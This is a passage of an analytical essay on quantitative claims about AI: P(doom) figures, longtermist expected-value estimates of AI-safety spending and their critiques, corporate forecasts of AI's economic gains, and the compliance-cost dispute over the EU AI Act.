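Two months later, one such figure was widely reported. TechSpot's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warns the AI race could end in human extinction* (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon announced on 8 September that he had left Anthropic. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, then wrote on X that AI could kill all humans, adding, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade."

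The estimate changed slightly as people repeated it. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) kept "more than" in the headline. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, dropped it, though she added that Hubinger considered current risks low. Shendruk (2026), a critic of the estimate, quoted Hubinger's "next decade" correctly in *Stop trusting the extinction math* but then wrongly described the danger as arriving by 2030, which applies the same probability to less than half the time.

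Support from a famous scientist made the figure look firmer without adding evidence. According to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026), Hinton told the BBC that 10 per cent "seems a not unreasonable estimate", which is the bottom of the range Rollo had given for him in July. Semafor's short item doesn't say what Hinton or Hubinger based his number on. Lawrence Winnerman (2026), in *Welcome to the P(Doom) Economy*, went further and claimed that the people building AI "have already calculated the odds", although Hubinger had offered only a personal opinion and no calculation.

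Within about a week, other writers were criticising the lack of any basis for the figures. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, pointed out that nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and that no field has a record of predicting one. He thinks most non-technical people, including journalists, still take the number as an expert estimate when Anthropic's head of alignment science says 10 per cent. Shendruk wrote that the figure adds "a sense of authority to an otherwise wild claim". Wright (2026), in *‘P(doom)’ Is Just Vibes Masquerading as Science*, made much the same complaint, and the economist Tim Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, joked about making up a number to avoid thinking the question through.

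The critics are right that no data support the 10 per cent, but it still has some value. Hubinger labelled it as his own opinion, and readers learn more about how worried he is from a stated probability than from "a real chance". Much of the false precision came from people repeating that opinion as a finding. Someone who accepted the 10 per cent would still need a cutoff to compare it with before deciding what to do, and Jones's cutoffs fall above or below 10 per cent depending on γ.

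## Should estimates of the value of reducing AI risk be taken literally?

People who argue for caution have also produced enormous estimates. Häggström's older worry was about one of them, Bostrom's 2013 claim that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. Existential risk covers human extinction and any permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) lays out the arithmetic. Bostrom assumed that a billion people would live on Earth at any one time for another billion years. If each lives for a century, that makes 10¹⁶ future lives. A millionth of a percentage point is one in a hundred million, and that fraction of 10¹⁶ lives is a hundred million.

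An author who wants to advise donors needs one more number, the reduction in risk that a dollar buys. The value of a donation is then:

future lives × reduction in risk per dollar × dollars given

In *The case for strong longtermism*, the philosophers Greaves and MacAskill (2021) argue that the most important feature of our actions today is their effect on the far future, and they fill in this formula for AI. They put the chance of an AI catastrophe over the coming century at 0.1 per cent, well below the 1 to 10 per cent that they take from expert opinion. They then estimate that $1 billion of careful spending would prevent at least 1 per cent of the catastrophes that would otherwise happen. The billion would therefore reduce the chance of catastrophe by one in 100,000, or one in a trillion for each $100. Their main estimate of the number of future beings is 10²⁴, so each $100 is worth a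 trillion lives.

In "The Case for Strong Longtermism", Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill expect readers to doubt their estimate of 10²⁴ future lives, which depends on space settlement or conscious computers, so they repeat the calculation with 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁴. The smallest figure assumes that humanity stays on Earth for a million years. They make the same calculation for other dangers and compare the value of reducing each one with that of providing bednets against malaria, which save a life for about $4,000.

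| What $100 buys | Lives, if 10²⁴ are to come | If 10¹⁸ | If 10¹⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety and policy | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| The asteroid survey NASA began in 1996 | 500 million | 500 | 0.05 |
| Preparing for pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Bednets, near-term effects only | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

In the last column, AI work scores 4,000 times as high as bednets, and nothing else that a donor could still fund scores higher than bednets. The asteroid figures rest on a count of asteroids and a known budget, while Greaves and MacAskill write that for AI safety there is "no hard quantitative evidence". The option with the weakest evidence therefore has by far the highest score. It may deserve that score, but a ranking of rough guesses would often put such an option first even if it didn't.

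### How much to believe a rough estimate

In GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator, criticized the habit of multiplying guesses together and ranking charities by the result, without regard to how solid each result was. He did not object to expected value as a goal. Suppose you are certain you can save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit, but your wild guess is that giving $1,000 to medical research would save two lives. If you took the estimates literally, you would let the child drown and donate the $1,000 instead.

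The beer-ranking website BeerAdvocate illustrates his remedy. It in effect gave every beer ten imaginary reviews at the site's average score, 3.66 out of 5. A beer with a single five-star review therefore scored 3.78, and one with a hundred five-star reviews scored 4.88. The imaginary reviews act as a "prior", the belief a person holds before seeing the evidence, and they matter less as real reviews come in.

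For charities, Karnofsky proposed a prior about how much good actions usually do, and asked Dario Amodei, later of Anthropic, to work out the formula. Suppose the prior is a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on zero with variance s², and someone produces an estimate x whose error has variance e². The best guess is the average of 0 and x, with each weighted by the inverse of its variance. That simplifies to:

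x × s² / (s² + e²)

Let s, the typical spread in how much good different actions do, be 1. If an estimate of 100 has an error of 1, it shrinks to 50. If the error is 10, it shrinks to 100/101, or about 1, and if the error is 100, it shrinks to about 0.01. In all three cases the estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is as likely to be too low as too high, but that does not justify taking it at face value.

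Karnofsky also objected to cutting an estimate by some round figure, such as 90 or 99 per cent, when it looks too good. The right cut depends on the estimate's error and the prior, and it can be far larger than one that feels cautious.

### Why the winner disappoints

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that a person who picks the option with the highest estimate should expect it to turn out worse than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased. This is because picking the highest estimate favors options that were overestimated by chance. For example, if ten charities all do exactly zero good and each estimate has a standard error of 1, the highest estimate will average about 1.5. With a hundred charities, it will average about 2.5.

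The curse is worse when some estimates are rougher than others. If the estimate for one of those ten useless charities had an error of 10 instead of 1, that charity would come top about 44 per cent of the time, and would then look about nine units better than nothing. AI safety could be in this position among the causes in Greaves and MacAskill's table, because its estimate is the least constrained.

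A standard remedy is hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which Smith and Winkler used, according to *The optimizer’s curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog. The analyst uses the whole group of options to judge how much they really differ, then pulls each estimate towards the group. This works well for hospitals or schools, which are numerous and have track records, but nobody has a track record of preventing AI catastrophes.

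Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their paper on the optimizer's curse gives some support to defenders of the AI estimate. They had found an error in their simulation and replaced the published figures for expected disappointment, but the new figures still show disappointment shrinking as the true values of the options move further apart. The curse therefore hardly matters if AI safety really is thousands of times better than the alternatives, but a defender who relies on this assumes what the estimate was supposed to establish.

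Donors face the same problem when they compare funding opportunities without a spreadsheet. Coverage Critic (2019) points out that informal comparisons also involve uncertainty, possible bias and something like a search for the best. A donor who chooses the cause that feels most promising is still selecting the highest of several uncertain judgments, but has no numerical estimates to shrink.

### Pascal's mugging

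The most extreme case is called "Pascal's mugging". A stranger demands $10 and threatens to use magic powers to harm an enormous number of people if you refuse. You think he is almost certainly lying, but he can always name a larger number, and at some point the expected harm of refusing exceeds $10. A person who takes expected value literally then has to hand over the money.

Karnofsky replies that a bigger threat should make us less willing to pay. He assumes that a baseless claim of X units has an error of X. With s = 1, the formula gives X/(X² + 1), which is close to 1/X when X is large, so a claim of a million units is worth about a millionth of a unit. Someone who gives the claim a 99.99 per cent chance of being worthless, and otherwise takes it literally, still values it at 100 units.

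This result depends on Karnofsky's assumption that the error grows with the claim. If the error stays at 10, a claim of 10,000 units is worth about 99, and larger claims are worth more. The assumption fits a mugger who made up his number on the spot. It fits an estimate of 10²⁴ future lives fairly well, since nearly all of that total comes from the most speculative scenarios. It fits the count of eight billion people now alive much less well, because we know that number to within a few per cent.

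### Whose prior?

In a comment on GiveWell's post, the philosopher Toby Ord agreed with adjusting estimates but not with Karnofsky's choice of prior. Someone who scores 150 on one IQ test will probably score lower on the next, and we can say roughly how much lower because we know how scores are distributed. Ord thought neither a normal distribution nor a log-normal one (a bell curve on a scale of multiples) was right for the mugger.

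His objection changes the results a great deal. With a normal prior, the estimate of 100 with an error of 10 shrank to 1. With a Cauchy prior, it shrinks only to about 98. The Cauchy distribution has a similar hump in the middle but much fatter tails, so extraordinary values are rare instead of practically impossible. Under the normal prior, a huge error was the likelier explanation of the high estimate, but now a huge opportunity is. The Cauchy prior still heavily discounts the mugger's claim. If the error is as large as the claim, the claim is worth about 1 unit, however big it is.

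A log-normal prior falls somewhere between. Suppose a donor thinks that good opportunities are typically about as good as bednets, give or take a factor of ten, and that the AI estimate could easily be out by a factor of a thousand. Applying Karnofsky's formula to the logarithms cuts the 4,000-fold advantage over bednets to a little over twofold. The estimate of a trillion lives per $100, which is 40 trillion times what bednets achieve, falls to about 23 times, so AI safety still comes out ahead in both cases.

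So the choice of prior can decide the answer, and Karnofsky admitted that he couldn't justify one formally. BeerAdvocate's rankings changed dramatically when it reduced its number of imaginary reviews. A commenter, David Barry, tried to work out a prior for charities treating a parasitic disease, starting from a published estimate of $100 per life saved. By his calculation, the typical charity saves a life for about $4,500 if the middle 95 per cent of such charities differ in cost-effectiveness by a factor of 10,000, but for about $260 if they differ only by a factor of ten. (Barry later noticed that he should have shrunk the $100 as well.) He was dealing with a treatable disease and real charities, whereas in AI safety people disagree even about which past projects belong in the comparison.

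Karnofsky preferred to present his intuition as an intuition and let others challenge it. Amodei said in the comments that he had meant the formula to show that literal estimates mislead, and he doubted that anyone could use it for precise calculation. He thought that talking about expected values has "a dangerously seductive quality", because the caveats seem to disappear once the numbers are written down. At the time, he was also sceptical that detailed modelling could help anyone choose between preventing global catastrophes and funding international aid, because most of the proposed dangers were poorly understood and far off.

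Karnofsky acknowledged that relying on intuition can be an excuse for believing what one wants to believe. In Porter's terms, he was asking people to trust judgement instead of a formula that outsiders could at least check, and a newly founded charity evaluator has to earn that trust.

### A danger that comes back every century

Thorstad questions the number of future lives rather than the priors. He accepts, for the sake of argument, that future people count fully and that we should maximise expected value. His first objection is that Bostrom's reduction in risk is much larger than it looks. To have even a 10⁻⁸ chance of surviving for a billion years, or ten million centuries, humanity must keep the risk of extinction below about two in a million in every century. Many longtermists put this century's risk at 15 to 20 per cent, roughly 100,000 times higher.

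His second complaint is that the estimates ignore the dangers that remain after one is averted. If humanity survives AI this century, a nuclear war or a pandemic could still destroy it in the next. If the risk is r in every century, the expected number of future centuries is (1 − r)/r, which is only four when r is 20 per cent.

Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* gives the value of cutting this century's risk by f percentage points' worth of probability as f × v/r, where v is the value of a century of human life. The formula lets us redo Bostrom's sum with his own billion lives per century:

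| Risk of extinction in every century | Expected future lives | Value of cutting this century's risk by a millionth of a percentage point |
|---|---|---|
| None for a billion years | 10¹⁶ | 100 million lives |
| 0.1% | 10¹² | 10,000 lives |
| 1% | 10¹¹ | 1,000 lives |
| 20% | 4 × 10⁹ | 50 lives |

Saving fifty lives is well worth doing, but it is too small a benefit to base a philosophy of history on. The table also shows that if the danger recurs, a higher risk makes reducing it less valuable, because a shorter future leaves less to save. Even removing all of this century's risk would be worth at most one extra century. People who think the danger is very high usually assume that this makes reducing it more valuable.

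Thorstad's third complaint is that Bostrom, Greaves and MacAskill base their population estimates on how many people a place could hold, although birth rates are falling below replacement in most rich countries and in many others. He cites one projection that no more than 20 to 30 billion people are still to be born, even without a catastrophe. On that figure, Bostrom's estimate of a hundred million lives falls to at most 300. In *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, Alexandrie and Eden (2025) likewise conclude that in standard population models it is not.

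"Mistakes" is a strong word for some of this. Thorstad has replaced one set of assumptions about the next billion years with another, and a constant risk of 20 per cent a century is no better measured than a risk of zero. But he has shown that an assumption most readers would not notice can change the answer by a factor of two million.

### Could AI end the danger?

The obvious reply is that the risk won't stay constant, since humanity may be passing through a "time of perils" after which it will be much safer. *High risk, low reward* compares two patients who each face a 20 per cent chance of dying every day, the first for a weekend and the second for a year. Both can expect a long life if they survive. It makes sense for the first to spend heavily on surviving the weekend. The second will almost certainly die anyway and might do better to enjoy the time left.

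In these models, the value of reducing risk depends heavily on how long the period of high risk lasts. Suppose the risk is 20 per cent a century during that period, and we can cut this century's risk by a tenth. If the period lasts two centuries and the risk then falls to 0.01 per cent a century, the cut is worth 160 centuries of human life. If it lasts fifty centuries, the cut is worth a tenth of one century. Thorstad doubts that growing wiser or richer will make us safe soon enough. But he sets aside the possibility that advanced AI itself would end the period of high risk, because it raises too many questions for one paper. For AI risk, this possibility matters most. Greaves and MacAskill argue that a superintelligence in control of civilisation could stay in control for as long as civilisation lasts, so whether its goals are good or bad might be settled only once.

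The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025) replies to Thorstad with a numerical example in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*. Suppose there is only a 10 per cent chance that humanity could reach a state of almost no risk, and only a 10 per cent chance that nothing else kills us first. Together, these doubts divide the value of preventing a catastrophe by a hundred, which makes little difference to a number like 10⁵².

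The logic is sound but limited. On the figures in the table above, a reader who is 99 per cent sure that the risk will always be 20 per cent, but gives a 1 per cent chance to Bostrom's billion safe years, should value the tiny reduction at about a million lives instead of 50. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Greaves and MacAskill relies on the same step. A 0.1 per cent chance that humanity lasts a billion years, with ten billion lives a century, gives 10¹⁴ expected lives, whatever happens in the other 99.9 per cent of cases.

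But then the whole estimate depends on the small probability someone assigns to the best scenario, and there is no evidence for choosing 1 per cent over 0.001 per cent. The problem of Pascal's mugging also returns, because dividing an astronomical number by a hundred to allow for doubt is the kind of round-figure discount that Karnofsky warned about. Bentham's Bulldog also suggests that the expected value of the future may be infinite. A commenter answered that if one action has infinite expected value then every action does, since each leaves some chance of the same infinite outcome, so the calculation can't favour any of them. Another commenter pointed out that the argument began with "there is a risky technology and a large future" but now also needs the technology to abolish all other risks, which donors who doubt superintelligence won't accept.

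### The case with modest numbers

Greaves and MacAskill believe their conclusion holds without the astronomical figures. To make AI work less cost-effective than bednets, they had to assume that there will be 10¹⁴ future people, that the risk from AI is 0.001 per cent, and that $1 billion removes only 0.001 per cent of that risk. Each $100 spent on AI work would then save a thousandth of a life. They call this combination of assumptions unreasonable, though they accept that the point is contentious.

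Thorstad's correction also brings the estimated value of reducing AI risk close to that of bednets. With the original figures for AI risk and for what $1 billion achieves, and ten billion lives a century, spending $100 is worth 100 lives. If humanity faces a total risk of 20 per cent in every century, that falls to 0.05 lives. This is still twice as good as bednets, but a twofold difference between a guess and a measurement doesn't show that reducing AI risk is the better use of money.

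For someone who shares Hubinger's view that the chance of AI killing everyone is about 10 per cent, the argument doesn't need to count future generations. If $1 billion removes 1 per cent of that risk, the reduction is the same 0.1 percentage points as in Gowers's calculation, and in expectation it saves about eight million people now alive, at $125 each. This argument doesn't depend on space colonies, and Thorstad's objections hardly apply to it, because it counts only people alive today.

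For $1 billion to do as well as bednets on these terms, it has to remove at least one part in 3,200 of the danger. Many people would guess that well-chosen research can achieve such a small reduction, but nobody has measured whether it does. Jones lacked the same measurement in his paper on safety spending and used random draws instead. Spending on safety could even do harm, for example by helping companies build powerful systems sooner. Greaves and MacAskill say it would be overly pessimistic to think that success is no more likely than making things worse. That is reasonable, but it concerns the direction of the effect and is little help in estimating its size.

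Even if p(doom) is high, small donors still face tiny probabilities. A government spending $1 billion would buy a risk reduction of one in a thousand, while a donor giving $10,000 would buy one in a hundred million, the same millionth of a percentage point that Bostrom began with. Greaves and MacAskill think small donors should reason much as a society would, since organisations accept gifts of all sizes and the first dollars probably do more than the last. Decision theorists have long disagreed about whether a person should act on such a small chance of saving everybody, though voters in large elections act on small chances all the time.

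Karnofsky's shrinkage still applies to this modest version, but only to one doubtful input, what the money achieves. People can investigate that input, unlike the population of the Milky Way, by asking which safety methods companies have adopted and whether those methods worked.

### What funders have done

GiveWell wrote in 2011 that every recommendation it made combined many kinds of evidence with "a strong dose of intuition". It preferred charities with strong evidence of doing a lot of good to charities with weak evidence of doing far more, and it gave most weight to conclusions supported by several unrelated lines of analysis. It still calculated cost-effectiveness. GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry* reports major problems in one of the best-known sources of cost-effectiveness estimates for aid. GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* describes a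 related habit called "cluster thinking", in which people are more hesitant to act when they trust the reasoning for an action less, even if its calculated value is the same.

Estimates of the cost of saving a life from malaria suggest why such caution is sensible. In 2011 a commenter described GiveWell as expecting a good international health charity to save a life for under $1,000. In 2020 and 2021 GiveWell's estimates for bednets were $4,000 to $5,000. Rising prices and different charities may explain part of the increase, but it occurred in one of the best-studied areas of philanthropy, where there is evidence from randomised trials.

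Karnofsky later ran Open Philanthropy, a large foundation and GiveWell's sister organisation. By Greaves and MacAskill's account, it was the only major foundation with advanced AI as a key focus in 2020, and it spent under $30 million a year on it. It was also still searching for better ways to help people in the short term, which it would have had little reason to do if it believed $100 could buy a trillion lives, or even a hundred. Open Philanthropy may have limited its AI spending partly because there were few good projects to fund, but its spending seems much closer to what Karnofsky advised than to what the estimates would recommend if taken literally.

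## How do banks and consultancies arrive at trillions of dollars from AI?

Jones assumed that AI would raise growth to 10 per cent a year and asked how much danger that would justify. Banks and consultancies have tried to estimate the gain itself, and three of their totals became especially well known. The oldest is a 2017 figure from the accounting and consulting firm PwC, which explained its calculation in *The macroeconomic impact of artificial intelligence* (2018). In March 2023, Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues at Goldman Sachs published *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth*, about generative AI, the kind that produces text, images and code. Three months later, McKinsey published a figure for 63 uses of generative AI, summarised in *AI could increase corporate profits by $4.4 trillion a year*.

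In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, first circulated in 2024, the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu (2025) got a far smaller result with a method anyone can repeat on a calculator.

| Estimate | Headline | What the number measures |
|---|---|---|
| PwC | Up to $15.7 trillion, or 14% | Extra world GDP in the year 2030 |
| Hatzius and colleagues | Almost $7 trillion, or 7% | Extra yearly world GDP, after a decade of widespread use |
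| McKinsey | $2.6–4.4 trillion a year | Potential corporate profits |
| Acemoglu | 0.66% | Extra US total factor productivity after ten years |

### Which work can AI do?

Hatzius and colleagues at Goldman began with O*NET, a database of the tasks in more than 900 American occupations. It sorts work into 39 activities, such as getting information or scheduling, and rates difficulty from 1 to 7. They judged that AI could take over 13 of the activities, up to a difficulty of 4. Working out the interest cost of financing a new building is rated 4, and analysing the cost of medical care in every US hospital is rated 6. They assumed that AI could not replace jobs done mainly outdoors or by physical labour. After weighting the tasks by importance and complexity, they concluded that AI could do a quarter of the work in the United States and 18 per cent of work worldwide.

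The database is real, but the list of 13 and the limit of 4 are judgements. With a limit of 2, AI would add 0.3 percentage points a year to growth in US labour productivity (output per hour worked). With a limit of 4 it would add 1.5 points, and with a limit of 6 it would add 2.9. Over ten years, those rates compound to about 3, 16 and 33 per cent.

PwC assessed whole jobs, using an algorithm to give each occupation a probability of automation by 2030, and counted every occupation above 0.7 as automated. It had no suitable data for China, so it used South Korea's. For Latin America, it used data from Chile, which produces 5 per cent of the region's output.

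### From exposed work to extra output

To estimate how much more the economy would produce if AI could do a quarter of all work, Goldman's economists had to make assumptions about what would happen to workers. They assumed that AI would replace workers in jobs where it could do at least half the tasks, which came to 7 per cent of US employment, and that most of these people would find new jobs that were only slightly less productive. Another 63 per cent would keep their jobs and get more done with AI's help, and the remaining 30 per cent would see little change.

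Hatzius and colleagues estimated the productivity gain for workers who keep their jobs from five studies of firms that had adopted earlier kinds of AI, where productivity typically grew 2 to 3 percentage points a year faster. Most of the headline gain comes from this step, since the boost is still 1.2 points a year if AI replaces nobody. They cautioned that generative AI differs too much from earlier AI to extend the old results with confidence. Early adopters may also be better run than other firms, or may be taking customers from rivals, and such gains would not spread to the whole economy.

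No country had statistics on the use of AI, so to estimate how productivity had responded to it in the past, PwC used the stock of software, databases, computer hardware and machinery per worker as a proxy, mostly with data from 1997 to 2015. In the United States, 1 per cent more of this equipment per worker was associated with 0.51 per cent more output per worker, and in China with 0.94 per cent more. PwC tried to filter out coincidental trends. Its approach is valid if AI affects productivity much as ordinary computers and machines did, which nobody could test in 2017.

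Some estimates for single industries were also very uncertain. The American figure for health, education and other services was 0.73, but it was not statistically distinguishable from zero. PwC used it anyway, and this sector ended up with the largest expected gain worldwide, at 21 per cent. The firm argued, reasonably, that a best guess is better than assuming no effect. However, it also replaced negative estimates with zero, so it removed noise only where it lowered the total. That probably made little difference, since the negative values were only −0.05 and −0.06.

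More than half of the $15.7 trillion, about $9.1 trillion, comes from better products rather than from workers' productivity. PwC and its partners collected nearly 300 possible uses of AI and scored each from 1 to 5 on questions such as how far AI could personalise the product. A call centre that treats every caller alike scored 5, because it had the most room to improve. Economists then converted the scores into what consumers would pay and fed the results into a model of the world economy in which higher demand attracts new firms, competition cuts prices and people buy more. PwC admitted that product quality was the hardest part to convert, because there was little research to draw on.

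### Adoption and what the totals leave out

Goldman's ten-year period starts only when about half of businesses use generative AI. Electric motors and personal computers reached that point roughly 20 years after they were invented. If the same gains are spread over 20 years instead of ten, the yearly boost halves, and over 30 years it falls to a third. Hatzius and colleagues considered all this so uncertain that they had not yet included the results in Goldman's baseline forecasts.

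PwC assumed that adoption would start slowly, speed up and level off. When it tested changes to its assumptions, the total was $11.2 trillion with slower adoption, $14.2 trillion with later adoption and $15.2 trillion with a smaller benefit from product quality. None of these tests changed the assumption that AI works like earlier computers, so $11.2 trillion may not be the bottom of the plausible range. PwC also left out the effects of adopting AI in the countries it grouped as "rest of world", including India, and any technology that nobody had yet conceived of. Both omissions could make the total too low.

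None of these calculations subtracts anything for accidents, crime or the dangers in Jones's model. The cost of the technology also gets little attention, although Goldman Sachs' *AI investment forecast to approach 200 billion globally by 2025* acknowledges that businesses must spend heavily on equipment and training before large gains arrive. Goldman's economists cite research showing that technology has removed jobs faster than it has created them since the 1980s, but their main estimate assumes that most of the people AI replaces find work again.

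### A gain of less than 1 per cent

Acemoglu used a version of Hulten's theorem, a result in economics that makes the calculation very short. If part of the economy becomes cheaper to run, the gain in total factor productivity is roughly that part's share of the economy multiplied by the saving. He took about 20 per cent of tasks as exposed to AI and assumed that firms would find it worthwhile to automate 23 per cent of those within ten years. Experiments with writers and customer-support staff suggested that AI saves 27 per cent of labour costs. Labour is a little over half of the total cost, so the overall saving is about 14.4 per cent:

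20% × 23% × 14.4% = 0.66%

That is the gain over the whole decade, or about 0.06 per cent a year. He expected a slightly larger rise in GDP, of roughly 1 per cent, because firms would also invest.

Acemoglu estimates that AI could do 20 per cent of work, close to Goldman's estimate of 25 per cent. But he expects firms to automate less than 5 per cent of all tasks, at a modest saving on each, whereas Goldman's economists estimate that nearly two-thirds of workers will become more productive every year for a decade.

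The 23 per cent is the easiest of his inputs to question, because it comes from a study of computer vision, AI that interprets images. That study asked whether it would pay to build a separate system for each task, but a language model can do thousands of different tasks with little extra work. If firms automated every exposed task, the gain would rise from 0.66 to 2.9 per cent with nothing else changed. If AI could do half of all tasks, firms automated 80 per cent of those and the saving was 30 per cent, the same multiplication would give 12 per cent. (The theorem is an approximation for small changes, so it becomes less reliable as the numbers grow.)

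*Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks why Acemoglu's estimate is so much lower than many other economists'. A condition in his abstract explains much of the difference. The theorem applies so long as AI works by making tasks cheaper or workers better at them. An AI that invented new products or sped up scientific research could add far more than the savings on today's tasks, and forecasters who expect double-digit growth usually have something like that in mind.

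### Value, profit and GDP

These totals measure different things, although they are all in dollars or per cent and so are easy for reporters to put side by side. GDP is the value of everything a country produces in a year, while Acemoglu's total factor productivity leaves out growth that comes from extra workers or equipment. McKinsey's "value" is a third measure, which the firm equates with corporate profits. Yet McKinsey also said the total was about the size of the United Kingdom's GDP, and Gordon and Murray (2023) repeated the comparison in Fortune.

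Suppose a company replaces a worker who costs $50,000 a year with software that costs $10,000. Its profit rises by $40,000. If the worker never finds another job, the country produces no more than before, and the owners' gain comes out of the worker's lost wages. If the worker does find a job, GDP rises by roughly what they produce in the new job. And if every competitor buys the same software, prices may fall until the extra profit is gone, though customers are better off. Profits can therefore rise by more than output does, or not rise at all when output grows.

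The estimates also differ in how easily an outsider can check them. Acemoglu's needs only three numbers. Anyone with O*NET could rebuild Goldman's estimate of exposed work, because Hatzius and colleagues list the 13 activities with examples of each level of difficulty. But they don't show how they reach their headline figure of 7 per cent. They expect AI to add 1.4 points a year to world productivity growth for ten years, which compounds to about 15 per cent. They mention that poorer countries would probably benefit later, which may explain part of the difference.

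PwC published its productivity estimates with their statistical tests, including the unfavourable results. But a critic would need the firm's scores for all the uses of AI and its model of the world economy to reproduce the total. McKinsey's figure seems the hardest to check, because it adds up separate judgements about what each of 63 uses would be worth to companies.

### Revised forecasts

PwC's *AI adoption could boost global GDP by an additional 15 percentage points* (2025) gives a best case for 2035, worth about one point of growth a year. That is nearly the same percentage as in PwC's 2017 forecast, but for a date five years later. The range is much wider. With less trust and cooperation, the gain falls to 8 per cent or even 1 per cent, as Cyprus Mail's *AI could boost global GDP by 15 per cent by 2035* (2025) reported, though its headline gave only the best case. According to PwC's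 published method, *Value in motion*, the scenarios began with workshops, articles and expert opinion, so the ends of the range are not statistical limits. They are still a better guide to PwC's uncertainty than the old range of $11.2 trillion to $15.7 trillion.

Goldman's economists became more cautious about timing. Goldman Sachs' *AI may start to boost US GDP in 2027* still forecast that AI would automate about a quarter of work in rich countries, but it put the boost to US growth at 0.4 percentage points by 2034. The earlier forecast of 1.5 points a year was for the decade after half of businesses have adopted AI, so both forecasts could be right. People could therefore quote the same bank to support either a large number or a small one.

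### What has happened so far

The clearest effect of AI on GDP so far comes from building it. Fortune (2025) reported a calculation by the Harvard economist Jason Furman that investment in information-processing equipment and software was only 4 per cent of US GDP in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92 per cent of GDP growth. Furman thought the economy would still have grown without the AI boom, because interest rates and electricity prices would have been lower and other industries would have grown more. He estimated very roughly that this might have made up for half of what the boom contributed.

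Imports reduce the effect further. If an American company spends $1 million on foreign chips, investment rises by $1 million, but statisticians subtract the same amount as imports, so GDP doesn't change. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) found that the boom gave an outsized boost to demand in the first three quarters of 2025 but contributed less to GDP growth once they allowed for imported hardware. Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, points out that the boom also supports GDP through the stock market, because people whose shares have risen spend more.

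None of this tests the trillion-dollar forecasts, which are about using AI. A data centre adds to GDP while it is being built, even if nobody ever finds a profitable use for it. Economists look for the effect of using AI in productivity figures, and the American ones are ambiguous. Labour productivity grew by about 2.5 per cent in the year to the first quarter of 2026. But CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* cites a measure of total factor productivity from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco that removes the effect of working people and machines harder. That measure grew by 0.07 per cent. Its similarity to Acemoglu's 0.06 per cent a year is a coincidence, because his figure is AI's contribution alone, while the Federal Reserve's covers everything that affects productivity. A single year of the Federal Reserve's measure is also too noisy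 to settle the argument.

AI's effect on company earnings is no clearer. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey published in August, eight in ten respondents said AI had made them more productive, but only 37 per cent saw any effect on their organisation's earnings, the same share as a year before. Three years earlier, McKinsey had valued generative AI in trillions of dollars of potential profit. ITPro's *A striking finding this year is the gap between individual gains* adds that rising operating costs are part of the problem. Some of the gain may also have gone to customers through lower prices, and some of the eight in ten may be overrating their own productivity.

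The technology has improved faster than the early estimates assumed. AI can now do several of the tasks that Goldman's economists rated at 6, such as studying international tax law or compiling data for a complex scientific report, and McKinsey finds companies using systems that carry out whole workflows on their own. By Goldman's arithmetic, that moves the boost from 1.5 percentage points a year towards 2.9. But if firms took 30 years instead of ten to realise the gains, the larger boost would fall to about 1 point a year, less than the original estimate for a much weaker AI.

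## How are economic estimates used in disputes over AI regulation?

In April 2021 the European Commission proposed the AI Act, a general EU law on artificial intelligence. Three months later the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, announced that the Act would cost Europe's economy €31 billion over five years. Its analyst Benjamin Mueller also forecast that investment in AI would fall by almost 20 per cent, in *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*. The Center is part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, which Tech Monitor describes as pro-industry. Haataja and Bryson call the Center a high-profile US lobbyist in *What costs should we expect from the EU’s AI Act?*

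Mueller started from a study supporting the Commission's impact assessment, though he described it as the impact assessment itself. The Commission paid for the study, which the Brussels think tank CEPS wrote with two consultancies. In *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) assumed an average AI system worth €170,000. They estimated how many minutes of work the proposed rules on matters such as training data and human oversight would require, priced the labour at €32 an hour, and added extra staff and outside services. The total was €29,277 a year, or 17 per cent of the system's value. They then divided a forecast of European spending on AI by €170,000 to get the number of systems, and multiplied that by the yearly compliance cost of each. With the higher of two market forecasts, the total rises from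 €2.7 billion in 2021 to €11.4 billion in 2025, and comes to €31.3 billion over the five years.

### A tenth of AI systems, or all of them

That sum treats every AI system in Europe as subject to the full rules. The main requirements in the proposal covered only "high-risk" systems, such as software that decides who gets a place at a school. Renda and colleagues therefore reduced their total twice, first by subtracting the cost of work that companies would do anyway, such as checking that a product is accurate, and then by assuming that 10 per cent of systems would be high-risk. CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), written by members of the study team, objected that Mueller had ignored both steps and "grossly exaggerated" the cost.

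The study's yearly figures make it possible to redo the sum for any share. These are the five-year totals, in billions of euros:

| Share of AI systems counted as high-risk | Full cost | After subtracting what companies already do | The same, with the lower market forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 31.3 | 24.2 | 10.4 |
| 35% | 11.0 | 8.5 | 3.6 |
| 15% | 4.7 | 3.6 | 1.6 |
| 10% | 3.1 | 2.4 | 1.0 |
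| 5% | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.5 |

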